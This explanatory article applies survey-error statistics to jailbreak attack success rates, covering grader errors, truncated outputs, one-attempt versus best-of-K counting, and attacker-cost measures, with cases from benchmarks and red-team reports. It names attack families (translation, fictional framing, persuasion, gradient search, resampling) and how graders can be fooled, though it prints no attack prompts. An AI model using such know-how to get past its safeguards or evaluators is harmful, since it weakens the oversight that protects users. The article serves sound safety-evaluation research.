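# Error sources in estimates of how often AI models can be jailbroken

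## What an attack success rate measures and how survey researchers divide error

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, and many add filters that screen what users send and what the model returns. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request these safeguards should block. Developers and outside researchers search for jailbreaks as part of adversarial testing, known as red teaming. They often summarize the results as an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, that ended in a jailbreak.

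An attack success rate has the same form as a survey estimate. Testers can't try every harmful request with every possible attack, so they try some and use the result as a guide to the rest, much as a pollster does with a thousand voters. Researchers disagree about how useful such a rate is, but its possible errors closely resemble those that survey statisticians have been naming and classifying for decades.

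### From a list of requests to a percentage

A test begins with a set of goals, which are harmful requests before anyone has applied an attack to them. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) was meant to standardize such tests and has 510 goals, from cybercrime to copyright violations. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 goals from an older collection called AdvBench.

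Next the testers apply attacks, which change the wording or setting of the request, or sometimes the model's configuration, to try to get an answer when the model would refuse the plain request. Nguyen and colleagues ran several types of attack, including translation, fictional framing, persuasion and automated search.

The testers then collect the model's responses. An attempt is one response for one goal under one attack. The temperature setting controls how randomly the model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word), and a cap on length limits how long the response can be. Mazeika and colleagues had each model always choose its most likely next token, which in principle gives the same response every time. Nguyen and colleagues ran two of their three models at a temperature of 0.8, the default of the software they used. At that setting, a model can refuse a request on one attempt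 and comply with the same request on the next.

A grader, which many papers call a "judge", decides whether each response counts as a success. The grader may be a person, a program that looks for phrases of refusal, or a second language model with written instructions, and the choice can move the measured success rate from near zero to near 100%. When Nguyen and colleagues tested translation attacks on three models, a keyword grader, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, passed 144 out of 150 responses. A language model that also rated responses on how specific and convincing they were passed 4 out of 150. The researchers read a set of 50 responses from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps anyone carry it out.

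Last comes the averaging. Let s be 1 for a goal that counts as a success and 0 for one that does not. For n goals,

rate = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

An attack success rate is an average of goals scored 0 or 1, but papers differ on when a goal scores 1. If testers make one attempt per goal, the average estimates the one-attempt rate, the chance that a single attempt on a random goal succeeds. If they make K attempts and count the goal as reached when any of them succeeds, it estimates the within-K rate, which is usually higher. Mazeika and colleagues define the rate over test cases, meaning attacked versions of a given goal. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out that the word "attack" in the name is misleading, because published rates generally give the fraction of goals that an attacker reached, not the fraction of attacks that worked.

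Every estimate has an estimand, the exact quantity that the testers want to know. To define it, Chouldechova and colleagues ask for a criterion of success that an ideal expert could apply, a distribution of goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works, such as resources and information. The counting rule, which turns attempts into a verdict on each goal, then determines the estimand's mathematical form. In an actual test, the grader stands in for the ideal expert and the prompt set for the distribution of goals, and either can be a poor substitute.

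NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes between using a benchmark score to measure how well a model does on the particular items tested and using it to estimate how well the model would do on the larger population of similar items. The goals in the test set are the entire population for the first purpose but only a sample for the second. Anyone who wants to know whether a model is safe to release needs the estimate for the larger population.

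### Total survey error

Total survey error is the full difference between a survey's estimate and the true value. Researchers divide it by the step at which each part arises. *Introducing the Total Survey Error framework* (Pennay, 2014) quotes the survey statistician Paul Biemer, who defines it as the "accumulation of all errors" in the design of a survey and the collection, processing and analysis of its data. According to *Total survey error* (Groves and Lyberg, 2010), the idea arose because real surveys only partly meet the conditions under which, in theory, a probability sample gives unbiased estimates.

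In "The total survey error framework", a section of his textbook *Bit by Bit*, Matthew Salganik traces the framework to the 1940s and divides errors into those of representation, which concern whom researchers talk to, and those of measurement, which concern what researchers learn from talking to them. *Survey Methodology* (Groves, Fowler and colleagues, 2009), a textbook for graduate students, goes through the steps of a survey under both headings and names the error that can arise at each step.

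*Overview of surveys*, a chapter on survey design, illustrates the representation side with its running example, a survey of how many pets American households keep. The target population is all US households with at least one adult. The sampling frame is the list from which the researchers draw their sample, here a postal file that covers nearly every address. Coverage error arises when the frame leaves out part of the target population. If the target were all adults, for example, a list of addresses would miss homeless people and prisoners. Sampling error arises because a sample can differ by chance from the frame it is drawn from. Nonresponse error arises when the households that reply differ from those that do not, and adjustment error arises when researchers use the wrong weights to correct for those differences.

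The measurement side covers the steps from a concept to a number in a data file. A question can fail to capture its concept, as when researchers want to know America's favorite pet but offer only "dogs" and "cats" as answers, which leaves out people who prefer turtles. The chapter treats this as a validity problem, and many survey researchers call it specification error. Measurement error in the narrow sense is the difference between the true answer to a question and the answer given, as when people forget, misunderstand or aren't fully truthful. Processing error arises afterwards, when staff edit the answers or sort free text into categories.

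Smith (2011), in *Refining the Total Survey Error Perspective*, argues that the term "total survey error" has become too broad and should either cover only differences between true and measured values or be renamed "total survey measurement variation." The same objection applies to jailbreak rates. If one laboratory reports the success rate for a single attempt and another reports the rate within 100 attempts, the two numbers can be far apart and both correct. The error comes from comparing them as if they measured the same thing.

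### Bias, variance and the size of the sample

Each of these errors can shift estimates in a consistent direction, make them vary at random, or both. To separate the two effects, Salganik imagines running the same survey 1,000 times. Bias is the difference between the average of the 1,000 estimates and the true value, and variance is how widely the estimates spread around their average.

Mean squared error combines the two. Write θ for the true value, p for the estimate from one survey, and m for the average of p over all the imagined repeats. Any single miss then has two parts:

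p − θ = (p − m) + (m − θ)

Square both sides and average over the repeats. The cross term drops out, because p − m averages to zero, and what remains is

mean squared error = average of (p − m)² + (m − θ)² = variance + bias²

For n goals drawn independently, with one attempt on each, the variance is m(1 − m)/n, so using four times as many goals halves the typical random error. The bias does not depend on n. If the people who write the goals never think of a certain kind of request, it will be missing even from a set of 20,000 goals, and a grader that counts gibberish as a success will do so however many goals are tested.

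Suppose the true rate is 20%, but flaws in the test make its estimates average 12%. The bias is then 8 percentage points. With 200 goals, the random error is about 2.3 points and the root mean squared error is 8.3 points. With 20,000 goals, the random error falls to 0.2 points and the root mean squared error to 8.0. Testing a hundred times as many goals barely reduces the total error, but it produces a very narrow confidence interval around the biased estimate.

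*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows this problem with real data. Messing had language models grade pairs of chatbot answers and computed ordinary 95% confidence intervals from one grader with one grading prompt. With 100 pairs, the intervals were about right. With 2,000 pairs, only 78% of them contained the target value, the average over three graders and five prompts. Messing treats the choice of grader as a source of variance, since another team could have picked a different one, but reducing this variance requires averaging over more graders rather than adding more items.

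Survey organizations seldom calculate a mean squared error for each of their statistics. According to Hansen, Benson and colleagues (2016) in *Survey Quality*, this is because every statistic needs its own calculation, the sources of error are hard to separate, and calculating the bias requires a true value that researchers often do not have. Groves and Lyberg see the framework's lasting value in survey design, where it helps researchers balance costs against several kinds of error. Red teamers probably find bias harder to measure than pollsters do, because a census can stand in for the truth about households, while the nearest substitute for jailbreaks is an expert's reading of the responses. That reading checks the grader but not the choice of goals and attacks.

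### From households to jailbreaks

Messing has already carried the idea over to AI under the name total evaluation error. That version deals with reliability, though, and leaves it to outside evidence whether the grader is right and whether the items cover their subject. With those two put back in, the correspondence looks like this:

| Survey error | In a survey of people | In a jailbreak test |
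|---|---|---|
| Specification error | The question misses the concept | The counting rule or success criterion fits a different question from the reader's |
| Coverage error | The address list omits part of the population | The prompt set omits kinds of harmful request, or the attack list omits attacks |
| Sampling error | Another draw would pick other households | Another draw would pick other goals |
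| Nonresponse error | Some households never reply, or skip a question | Filters block some outputs; others come back empty or truncated |
| Measurement error (respondent) | People forget, misunderstand or misreport | The model under test responds differently from one attempt to the next, or differently in tests than in use |
| Processing error (coding) | A coder puts an answer in the wrong category | The grader marks a failure as a success, or the reverse |
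| Adjustment error | The weights are wrong | The average gives some kinds of harm too much weight |

The analogy with survey research is imperfect. A pollster interviews a thousand people once each, while a red teamer sends hundreds of prompts to one model, so the sampled units are the prompts.

A more serious problem is that attackers choose their inputs. An average over goals and attacks describes someone who picks both at random. The attackers that safeguards are meant to stop will drop what fails and reuse what works, so the best attack matters far more for them than the average one.

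There is also no list of all attacks comparable to the US postal service's file of nearly every household, because people keep inventing attacks, often against one particular model. Chouldechova and colleagues define a jailbreaking method as a process that takes in a model, some prompts and a grader and produces attacks. On that definition, the population of attacks depends partly on the attacker's skill and budget. Testers can name the known attacks they left out, but they cannot measure coverage error for attacks because they don't know what share of all attacks they covered.

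### Blocked, empty and truncated outputs

Nonresponse is the survey error category that fits least well. A model's refusal of a harmful request is a data point, unlike a household's refusal of an interview, because refusal is the outcome the safeguards should produce. The awkward cases are outputs that are neither an answer nor the model's own refusal: a block by the provider's filter, a server error, an empty response, or text cut off by the length limit.

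*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) grades about 215,000 responses. It treats blocks and error messages from the provider as refusals, and its keyword grader never counts an output shorter than 10 characters as a successful jailbreak. Counting blocks as refusals is reasonable if the estimand concerns the whole service, including its filters, but if it concerns the model alone, a block hides how the model would have responded. Server errors are poor evidence about both the service and the model.

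Empty outputs can push a rate up instead. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study whose automated grader counted responses as successes when they contained only an end-of-text or unknown-word marker, until the researchers filtered them out. Dropping items is also risky, because a jailbreak test that dropped refusals would lose the responses that count in the model's favor. Messing left 3 refusals out of a safety dataset and kept 141 responses, which hardly matters at that scale.

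Papers score truncated outputs in conflicting ways. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026), which tests attacks that plant instructions in a model's input, counts any output that reaches the token limit as a failed attack. The paper notes that if one experimental condition produces more truncation than another, the limit alone can create a gap between them. One model reached a limit of 1,536 tokens in 11.8% of its outputs under one condition, and its limit was raised to 4,096. *GlyphBench* (2026), which concerns problem-solving and not safety, keeps truncated outputs in the denominator and marks them correct if the answer can already be extracted. Further training of its model cut the truncated share from 22.55% to 6.54%, so a before-and-after comparison that scored every truncated output as a failure would mix a change in length with a change in skill.

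The choice of convention can outweigh other sources of error. On a multiple-choice test that Messing analyzed, differences in prompt wording explained 2.7% of the variance of the average score. This figure excludes one wording that lacked the instruction to answer with a letter. The length limit cut off many of the responses to that wording, and if Messing had included it and counted those responses as wrong, prompt wording would have explained 70% of the variance. In jailbreak tests, Mazeika and colleagues found that the length limit alone could change a keyword-graded attack success rate by up to 30%, plausibly because a longer response leaves more room for a refusal phrase to appear. They fixed the limit at 512 tokens for all models.

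### One reported rate of 12%

Suppose a company tests a model on 200 goals, using one attack and one attempt per goal. The grader counts 24 responses as successful attacks, so the company reports an attack success rate of 12%.

Sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7.5% to 16.5%, if the goals are independent draws from a larger pool. A rerun on the same 200 goals might give 21 or 27 successes, because the model's responses vary.

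A customer who worries about persistent users needs the within-10 rate, which is the share of goals on which at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If every attempt on every goal has an independent 12% chance of success, this rate is 72%. If attempts always succeed on 24 goals and never succeed on the other 176, it is 12%. The company cannot tell these cases apart with one attempt per goal.

Suppose the prompt set holds only short, direct requests, while half of the harmful requests in real use arrive inside long documents, where the attack works 20% of the time. The success rate in real use is then 16%. Suppose also that an attack missing from the company's list works on 30% of the original goals. The 12% figure then understates how often an attacker who knows that attack would succeed.

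Of the 176 recorded failures, 20 were outputs that hit the length limit. Excluding them makes the rate 24 out of 180, or 13.3%. If all 20 would have complied with more room, the rate is 44 out of 200, or 22%. The grader's errors can also make the rate too high. An expert rereads the 24 successes and finds 8 of them useless, which leaves 16 out of 200, or 8%. Rereading the failures might raise the rate again by finding successes that the grader missed.

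The average also depends on how the categories of goals are weighted. Suppose 150 of the goals concern fraud, with 6 successes, and 50 concern malware, with 18 successes. The success rate over all 200 goals is 12%. The rate is 4% for fraud and 36% for malware, so a company that gave the two categories equal weight would report 20%.

These shifts can cancel out. If 8 of the 20 truncated outputs would have complied, they exactly offset the 8 useless responses that the grader wrongly counted as successes, and the company's 12% is correct by accident.

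## Four views of what a reported rate is worth

Researchers disagree about how much anyone can conclude from a figure like this company's 12%. Some think rates become useful, at least for ranking models, once everyone runs the same test. Others reply that most comparisons between rates lack support even then. A more moderate view is that a test supports some claims but not others, and that fairly simple statistics can show which. A fourth group would rather measure how much money, time or computing power an attacker needs for a jailbreak.

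### Shared benchmarks and the case for rankings

Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different test setups in ten papers on automated red teaming. The papers rarely compared the same attacks, so readers couldn't tell from the published rates which attack was strongest. Mazeika and colleagues used HarmBench to run 18 attacks against 33 models and defenses with the same goals and grader. They found no attack that worked well against all of them and no defense that stopped every attack. This pattern would have been hard to see in papers that each used their own test.

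People can also game a fixed test. Someone who tunes an attack against a particular grader can raise the attack's score without making the responses more harmful. Mazeika and colleagues found several papers that scored an attack with the same measure it had optimized. They therefore set aside 410 of their 510 goals as a test set that nobody may tune on. They also tested graders on awkward cases, such as harmless paragraphs and responses that begin with a refusal and then comply.

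In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) also complained that papers calculated success rates and costs in incomparable ways, and that many kept their attack prompts private. Their benchmark has 100 goals, a common grader checked against human labels, and a public archive of the prompts each attack produced, for others to reuse. They did not standardize the attacks, because a serious attacker adapts to the defense.

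A benchmark can also compare a model's safety scores with and without attacks. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents such a test from MLCommons, an industry consortium. MLCommons uses the same grader in both conditions and calls the difference in scores the "Resilience Gap". Across 39 text models, the attacks lowered the average safety score by 19.81 percentage points. If the grader is too lenient by the same amount in both conditions, the error cancels out of the gap. MLCommons could therefore describe this early version as giving "a stable signal" while still planning a more accurate grader.

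Similar reasoning supports rankings of models. Suppose a grader correctly marks 70% of successful jailbreaks as successes and wrongly marks 10% of failed attempts as successes, whichever model it grades. Two models with true rates of 10% and 30% will then have measured rates of 16% and 28% on average. Both measured rates are wrong and the gap between them is too small, but the order is right, which may be enough for someone choosing between the two models.

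There is some evidence that rankings of models hold up when the goals change. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, ran the same attacks on goals from HarmBench and from JailbreakBench. They got almost the same ranking from both sets, with a rank correlation of at least 0.91 on every measure they used. However, 27% of JailbreakBench's goals come from HarmBench or a related competition. They also used the same grader for both sets, so the result doesn't show whether rankings hold up when the grader changes.

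Nguyen and colleagues tested three models with eight attacks and scored the results with three graders. Under every grader, Vicuna had the highest average rate, followed by Qwen3 and then Llama 2, even though Vicuna's average ranged from 28% with one grader to 87% with another. But the ranking of attacks depended on the grader, with translation attacks ranking first of the eight under two graders and last under the third.

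Three models is a small sample, and the ranking of models can also depend on the grader. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based grader, but 64% and 36% with a language model as the grader.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that standardizing the test is not enough, using an analogy from medicine. Suppose that 65% of the patients who receive a new treatment in a trial survive for three years, against 40% of those who receive standard care. The descriptive claim is that more patients in the trial survived on the new treatment, which nobody disputes. The inferential claim is that more patients would survive in the wider population, which requires at least a significance test. The evaluative claim is that the new treatment is superior, which also depends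 on whether three-year survival is the right measure, given side effects and cost. Researchers take the same steps when they conclude that a new attack is better than an old one because it succeeds on 65% of goals rather than 40%.

The trial compares two estimates, but the conclusion concerns two estimands. In a jailbreak test, an ideal expert's success criterion (s), the distribution of goals (D) and the attacker's conditions (C) together define the estimand, and Chouldechova and colleagues call this combination a probabilistic threat model. With one attempt per goal, the estimand is

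α = probability that s = 1 for the model's response to a goal drawn at random from D, under conditions C

Researchers start with a concern, such as a model that helps criminals, and define it precisely in a threat model. They then build and run a test that approximates the threat model. If the test approximates it badly, the result is measurement error. If the threat model itself misses the original concern, there is a conceptual gap, which more accurate measurement cannot fix. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining undesirable behavior as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A test could measure that perfectly and still be useless as a test of safety.

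On this account, two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. One of them, conceptual coherence, requires that the estimands be worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another would fail this condition however many patients it enrolled. A published comparison in which one attack had 392 attempts per goal and the other had one fails it too. Estimands can also differ in whether the attacker could tune the attack on the goals that count toward the score, or in whether a single attack had to work on every goal.

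Comparisons between kinds of harm are often incoherent too. If a model complies with more requests about adult content than about crime, the reason may be that the two lists of requests differ in difficulty. The comparison would make sense if both lists matched what users really ask, because the higher rate would then mean that the model complies harmfully more often in real use.

Measurement validity requires that each rate measure its estimand. Unsuitable prompts can violate this requirement. One study's list of harmful requests included a question about tips for using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without violating any reasonable reading of the providers' policies. Grading errors can also make a rate invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which a grader is 80% accurate on each of two equally vulnerable models, yet their average measured rates are 60% and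 46% because the mix of false alarms and missed successes differs between them.

The main reply to the makers of benchmarks is that an identical procedure is neither sufficient nor necessary for a fair comparison. A bad grader doesn't change the ranking if it is equally bad for every model, but using the same grader everywhere does not guarantee that. Keeping the same prompts isn't enough either, because if a developer trains a new model on the benchmark's goals, the test no longer measures what it measured before. And some fair tests need different prompts. A test of toxic speech in Canada, for example, would need different prompts in English and French, under one shared definition.

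The argument gives a strong account of what can go wrong. Its evidence that comparisons often do go wrong comes from case studies of well-known papers, not a count across the literature, so it doesn't show how many published comparisons would fail. Uneven grading can easily create a difference of 5 points between two models, but it is much less likely to create one of 60.

### Calculating what a test supports

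To judge a gap between two scores, readers need to know how large a gap chance alone could produce. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) proposed applying the usual tools of survey statistics to any AI test, treating its questions as a random sample. Developers would report a standard error with each score and check in advance whether a test is large enough to detect the difference they care about. Miller also recommends comparing models question by question, since a score by itself usually means little.

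The last suggestion can change a conclusion. Suppose the company with the 12% rate tests a rival's model on the same 200 goals and records 36 successes, against 24 for its own. Treating the results as two separate samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 13 points for the 6-point gap, so the models may be equally vulnerable. But if attacks succeeded against both models on 17 of the goals, comparing the results goal by goal narrows the interval to about 1 to 11 points, which excludes zero.

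Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same outlook to safety claims. Kaur accepts the criticisms of red-teaming statistics but not the conclusion some people draw from them, that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Kaur again uses medicine as the model. Early drug approvals relied on the absence of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety, and disasters such as thalidomide followed. Regulators continued to use trials but began to require ones large enough to support the claims that companies wanted to make.

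Kaur sets three conditions for an AI test. The sample must be large enough to separate signal from noise. The test inputs must represent those the model will receive in use. The model must also perform well on requests and attacks outside the test, not just refuse certain phrasings it has learned.

Kaur turns the first condition into a formula for how far a result should shift the odds that a model is unsafe. Suppose an unsafe model would produce harm on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on half as many. A run of 458 prompts without a single harmful response then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of ten. If the unsafe model would produce harm on only 0.01% of prompts, the same shift takes about 46,000 prompts. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, is therefore large enough to test for the more common harm but far too small for the rarer one. A laboratory can do this calculation before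 running a test and decide what claims the results could support.

Kaur also argues that an attack success rate on its own is the wrong thing to report. Suppose a red-teaming campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. It then fails on 10% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones, so a failure against a new model lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead broke 85% of acceptable models, a failure would lower those odds by a factor of only 1.5. To interpret a failed campaign, testers need to run it against a reference model that they know to be unsafe, and they need some idea of how often it breaks an acceptable one. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build unsafe reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

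The calculations need a harm rate as an input, and Kaur had to assume one because few estimates have been published for leading models. The calculations also address only sample size. A clean test result puts no upper limit on harm in actual use unless there is some reason to think that the test prompts resemble the ones users send. The calculations can therefore show that a test is too small to support a claim, but not that a large test is good enough.

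### Measuring the attacker's cost

All of this assumes that a success rate, suitably qualified, is worth estimating. Security engineers have traditionally asked how much effort it takes to break a system, which they call its work factor. Ehghaghi and colleagues want to measure the same thing for language models. They imagine two models that receive a request for a defamatory article. The first complies at once, and the second complies only on the tenth attempt. With a budget of ten attempts, both have a success rate of 100%, although the second takes ten times as much effort.

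An alternative to reporting a single rate is to plot the share of goals reached against the amount of computation the attacker has used. This shows differences between attacks that a single rate hides. Against an 8-billion-parameter model with no safety training, three attacks all reached every goal within ten queries, but the least efficient needed 6.4 times as much computation as the most efficient to reach half of the goals.

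However, computation is an imperfect measure of effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues count the target model's computation as part of the attacker's effort. Between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models of one family, the computation that a low-compute template attack needed to reach half the goals grew 2.8-fold, while its success rate within ten queries fell only from 99% to 94%. Part of that increase in computation arises because a larger model uses more for every response, and an attacker who uses a commercial service sees this only in the price, if at all.

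The time a jailbreak takes is easier to understand. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, Davies (2025) said that the team had broken every model it had tried. Models can still be compared by how long they take to break. One took the team about 10 minutes, and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. The time can also vary within a model. One model took about 5 hours for requests about biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies called time a "pretty rough metric". The 10-minute jailbreak used a public attack that the team already knew, so the time depends on the testers' knowledge as well as the model's defenses.

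For its ranking of AI models, the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI estimates what someone with its toolkit would spend to find one universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that works on most requests in a domain. The ranking assumes an attacker who has many questions, as someone seeking help with a weapon would, and needs one reliable method to get them all answered. This attacker can also switch models if one is too hard to jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports costs from $58 for the weakest of four leading models to more than $14,000 for the strongest two, on which the toolkit found no universal jailbreak. In the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues caution that for attackers without the toolkit, these sums show relative difficulty rather than actual prices.

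A measure of cost does not get rid of the success rate, because it has one inside it. *TRACE* (2026), which concerns attacks spread over a conversation, gives the relation as

cost per successful jailbreak = average spending per goal / attack success rate

An error in the reported rate changes the estimated cost of a successful jailbreak. Suppose an attacker spends $3 on each goal. At the company's reported rate of 12%, each success costs an average of $25. If an expert rereads the responses and the rate drops to 8%, the average cost rises to $37.50.

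FAR.AI's figure also depends on a success rate, because Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the goals in a domain. In a preliminary check against human labels, their grader missed 21 of 61 real successes on biological goals, or 34%. At that rate, even a jailbreak that worked on every biological goal would score about 66% on average, below the threshold, which would make the model look more expensive to break than it is.

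*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a compromise. It still averages over goals, but a success counts for less the more additional steps the attacker needed. The resulting number reflects both frequency and effort, which makes it harder to tell which of the two has changed. Someone must also choose how steep the discount is, and a different choice could change how the attacks rank.

### Red teaming to find examples

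Much red teaming doesn't need a rate or a price. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt it from their criticism because testers often want examples of harmful behavior, including kinds nobody had thought to look for, and an example is useful without a count of attempts. Davies describes the institute's daily work as this kind of red teaming. The team finds attacks, reports them to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and works with them on fixes.

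An example that testers can reproduce also proves that the model is capable of the harmful response, which a rate cannot prove. Kaur points out that a run of tests with no harmful responses, however long, is weak evidence that a model is incapable of a rare one, because a model capable of it would usually pass too.

Problems start when someone later turns the collection of examples into a percentage. Good testers concentrate on the places where they expect a model to fail, so the share of their prompts that succeed depends heavily on where they chose to look. That share can also rise from one year to the next because the testers have improved, even if the model hasn't changed.

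### Where the views part

The sides disagree partly about which quantity to estimate, but they are closer on this than they seem. Nguyen and colleagues suggest plotting the share of goals reached against the number of requests. Readers can use such a curve to find the success rate for a given number of requests, or the number of requests needed for a given success rate. It would therefore serve benchmark makers and those who prefer to measure the effort an attack takes equally well. Readers would still have different needs, since a customer choosing between two models can manage with a ranking, while a developer deciding whether to release one needs to know the actual success rate.

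They differ more on whether the tested goals and attacks represent the ones that matter. Chao and colleagues concede that running attacks developed on an undefended model against a defended one gives only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. Timm and colleagues leave out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, so a capable attacker's cost may be lower than their estimate. Both omissions make the model look safer than it is, because the rate is too low or the cost is too high. A ranking of models could still hold if the missing attacks would affect every model about equally, but nobody can check that without running them.

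Chouldechova and colleagues point to established statistical methods for correcting grading errors, but these require the grader's error rates for each model and each attack, which few studies report. Timm and colleagues did break down their grader's errors by model, using 600 responses with human labels, and concluded that the errors do not affect comparisons between models. This is some evidence for the assumption behind benchmark rankings. No correction will help if experts disagree about which responses count as harmful, because there is then no agreed true value to correct toward.

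The remaining question is whether repeating the test would give the same result. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran each of their configurations with ten random seeds, and on HarmBench the 95% intervals for success within ten queries extended no more than 3 points either way. This suggests that reruns of one setup with one grader would give similar results. There is much less evidence that measures of human effort are repeatable. When an expert chooses each prompt based on the last response, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. By that standard, the 10 minutes and seven hours that Davies reported are one trial each. A forty-fold difference is probably still real, but a difference between 30 minutes and an hour might disappear if another team tried the same two models.

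## One attempt or many: how the counting rule changes the rate

Testers use "attack success rate" for both one-attempt rates and within-K rates. In a within-K rate, a goal counts as reached if any of K attempts succeeds, so for the same model, attack and grader, the within-K rate can't be lower than the one-attempt rate and is often several times as high.

### How attempts add up

Take a single goal, and let p be the chance that one attempt on it succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so

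chance of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose p is 0.01. The chance of at least one success is 1% with one attempt, about 60% with 90 attempts and 98% with 392. The chance rises only because the attacker gets more attempts, since the model is equally resistant on each one.

Independence is a reasonable assumption when the attacker resends the same prompt and the model draws a fresh response at random. Settings like HarmBench's remove the randomness, so repeating a prompt should gain the attacker nothing. The formula also fails for attacks that adapt to the model's earlier responses.

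### Goals of unequal difficulty

The formula describes one goal, but a reported rate averages over many, some much easier to reach than others. For example, two models tested on the same 100 goals could both have an average success rate of 5% per attempt. On Model A, every goal has a 5% chance of success, while on Model B, 10 goals have a 41% chance and the other 90 have a 1% chance.

| Attempts per goal | Goals reached, Model A | Goals reached, Model B |
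|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 100 | 99% | 67% |

Within ten attempts, attackers succeed on twice as many goals with Model A as with Model B, because they soon achieve Model B's easy goals and then make slow progress on the rest. Model A's column matches what the formula gives for an average one-attempt rate of 5%, and these are the highest results possible with that average. Any spread in difficulty across goals lowers the within-K rate, so the one-attempt rate alone gives only an upper limit on it.

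The spread can also reverse a ranking. If Model A's chance were 3% on every goal, it would look safer than Model B with one attempt (3% against 5%) and less safe with ten (26% against 19%). Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found such a reversal between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. With one attempt, an attack that perturbs the text at random had a lower success rate than an attack that uses a specially trained model, but with 15 attempts its rate was higher.

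Feng and colleagues describe the spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Its shape near zero, which a parameter called α controls, determines how fast the within-K rate grows once K is large. If testers have measured the rate within n attempts, the predicted rate within a larger number N is

rate within N ≈ 1 − (1 − rate within n) × (n/N)^α

If attackers reach 60% of goals within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, they should reach about 80% within 1,000. A smaller α means more goals have success chances close to zero, so the share reached rises more slowly with additional attempts.

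To test the method, Feng and colleagues made 100 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench goals and predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts for 12 combinations of attack, model and grader. The predictions missed by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each goal's observed share of successes into the formula for a single goal, missed by 12.04 points. It tends to predict too low a rate because it treats a goal with no successes in 100 attempts as having no chance of success in any number of attempts. In one case the simpler method predicted 77%, the method's fitted curve predicted 89%, and the measured rate was 93%.

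The curve is fitted to one combination of attack, model, grader and goals, and it may not fit another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that nearly every attempt succeeded for some goals, while attempts rarely succeeded for a long tail of others. A single Beta curve cannot represent this pattern.

Testers who have made at least K attempts per goal don't need to extrapolate. If c of n attempts on a goal succeeded, the standard estimate of its chance of success within K attempts is

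1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one success in 20 attempts, the estimate for K = 10 is 50%, because a random half of the attempts has an even chance of containing the success. Putting the observed 5% into the earlier formula would give only 40%. A laboratory that saves the result of every attempt can therefore report the rate for any K up to n from one set of data.

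### Best of 392 against a single response

Chouldechova and colleagues reexamined a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. The success rate was 0.89 for an attack that varied the model's generation settings and 0.31 for one based on gradient search. The original researchers concluded that varying the settings was more effective.

For each goal, the study collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a grader decided whether it was a success. The gradient search ran for 500 steps per goal, after which the study drew a single response to the final prompt. The 0.89 is therefore close to the rate of success within 392 attempts, while the gradient search's 0.31 is a one-attempt rate. If each attempt at a goal has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%, so a very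 weak attack could score 0.89 under the more generous rule. A fairer comparison would also have given the gradient search 392 attempts, using prompts from its intermediate steps. The published numbers don't show which attack would then have scored higher.

Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how much of the improvement came from the settings themselves. They drew 49 responses to each of the study's 100 requests under every setting, without changing the wording. On the 13B model, the one-attempt success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. The rate of success within 49 attempts rose as the settings made responses more random.

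The spread of success chances across goals explains the difference. At the more random settings, the chance of success fell on many goals but rose from practically zero to slightly above zero on others. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but over 49 attempts the difference between no chance and a small chance is large. The result is less clear on the smaller 7B model, where the one-attempt rate did rise with temperature, so the settings themselves seem to have had some effect there.

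Readers can't always work out the counting rule from its name. Some papers use "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one of several attacks worked, while others use it for the success rate of the single best attack. If one attack works on goals 1 to 50 and another on goals 51 to 100, the "Top-1" rate is 100% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

### Asking again without an attack

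Extra attempts raise the success rate by themselves, so an attack given 50 attempts should be compared with 50 attempts at the unaltered request. A large comparison of 17 attacks instead allowed about 50 attempts per request for the attacks but only one for the unaltered requests. On Llama 2 7B Chat, that single attempt succeeded for 31% of the 160 requests.

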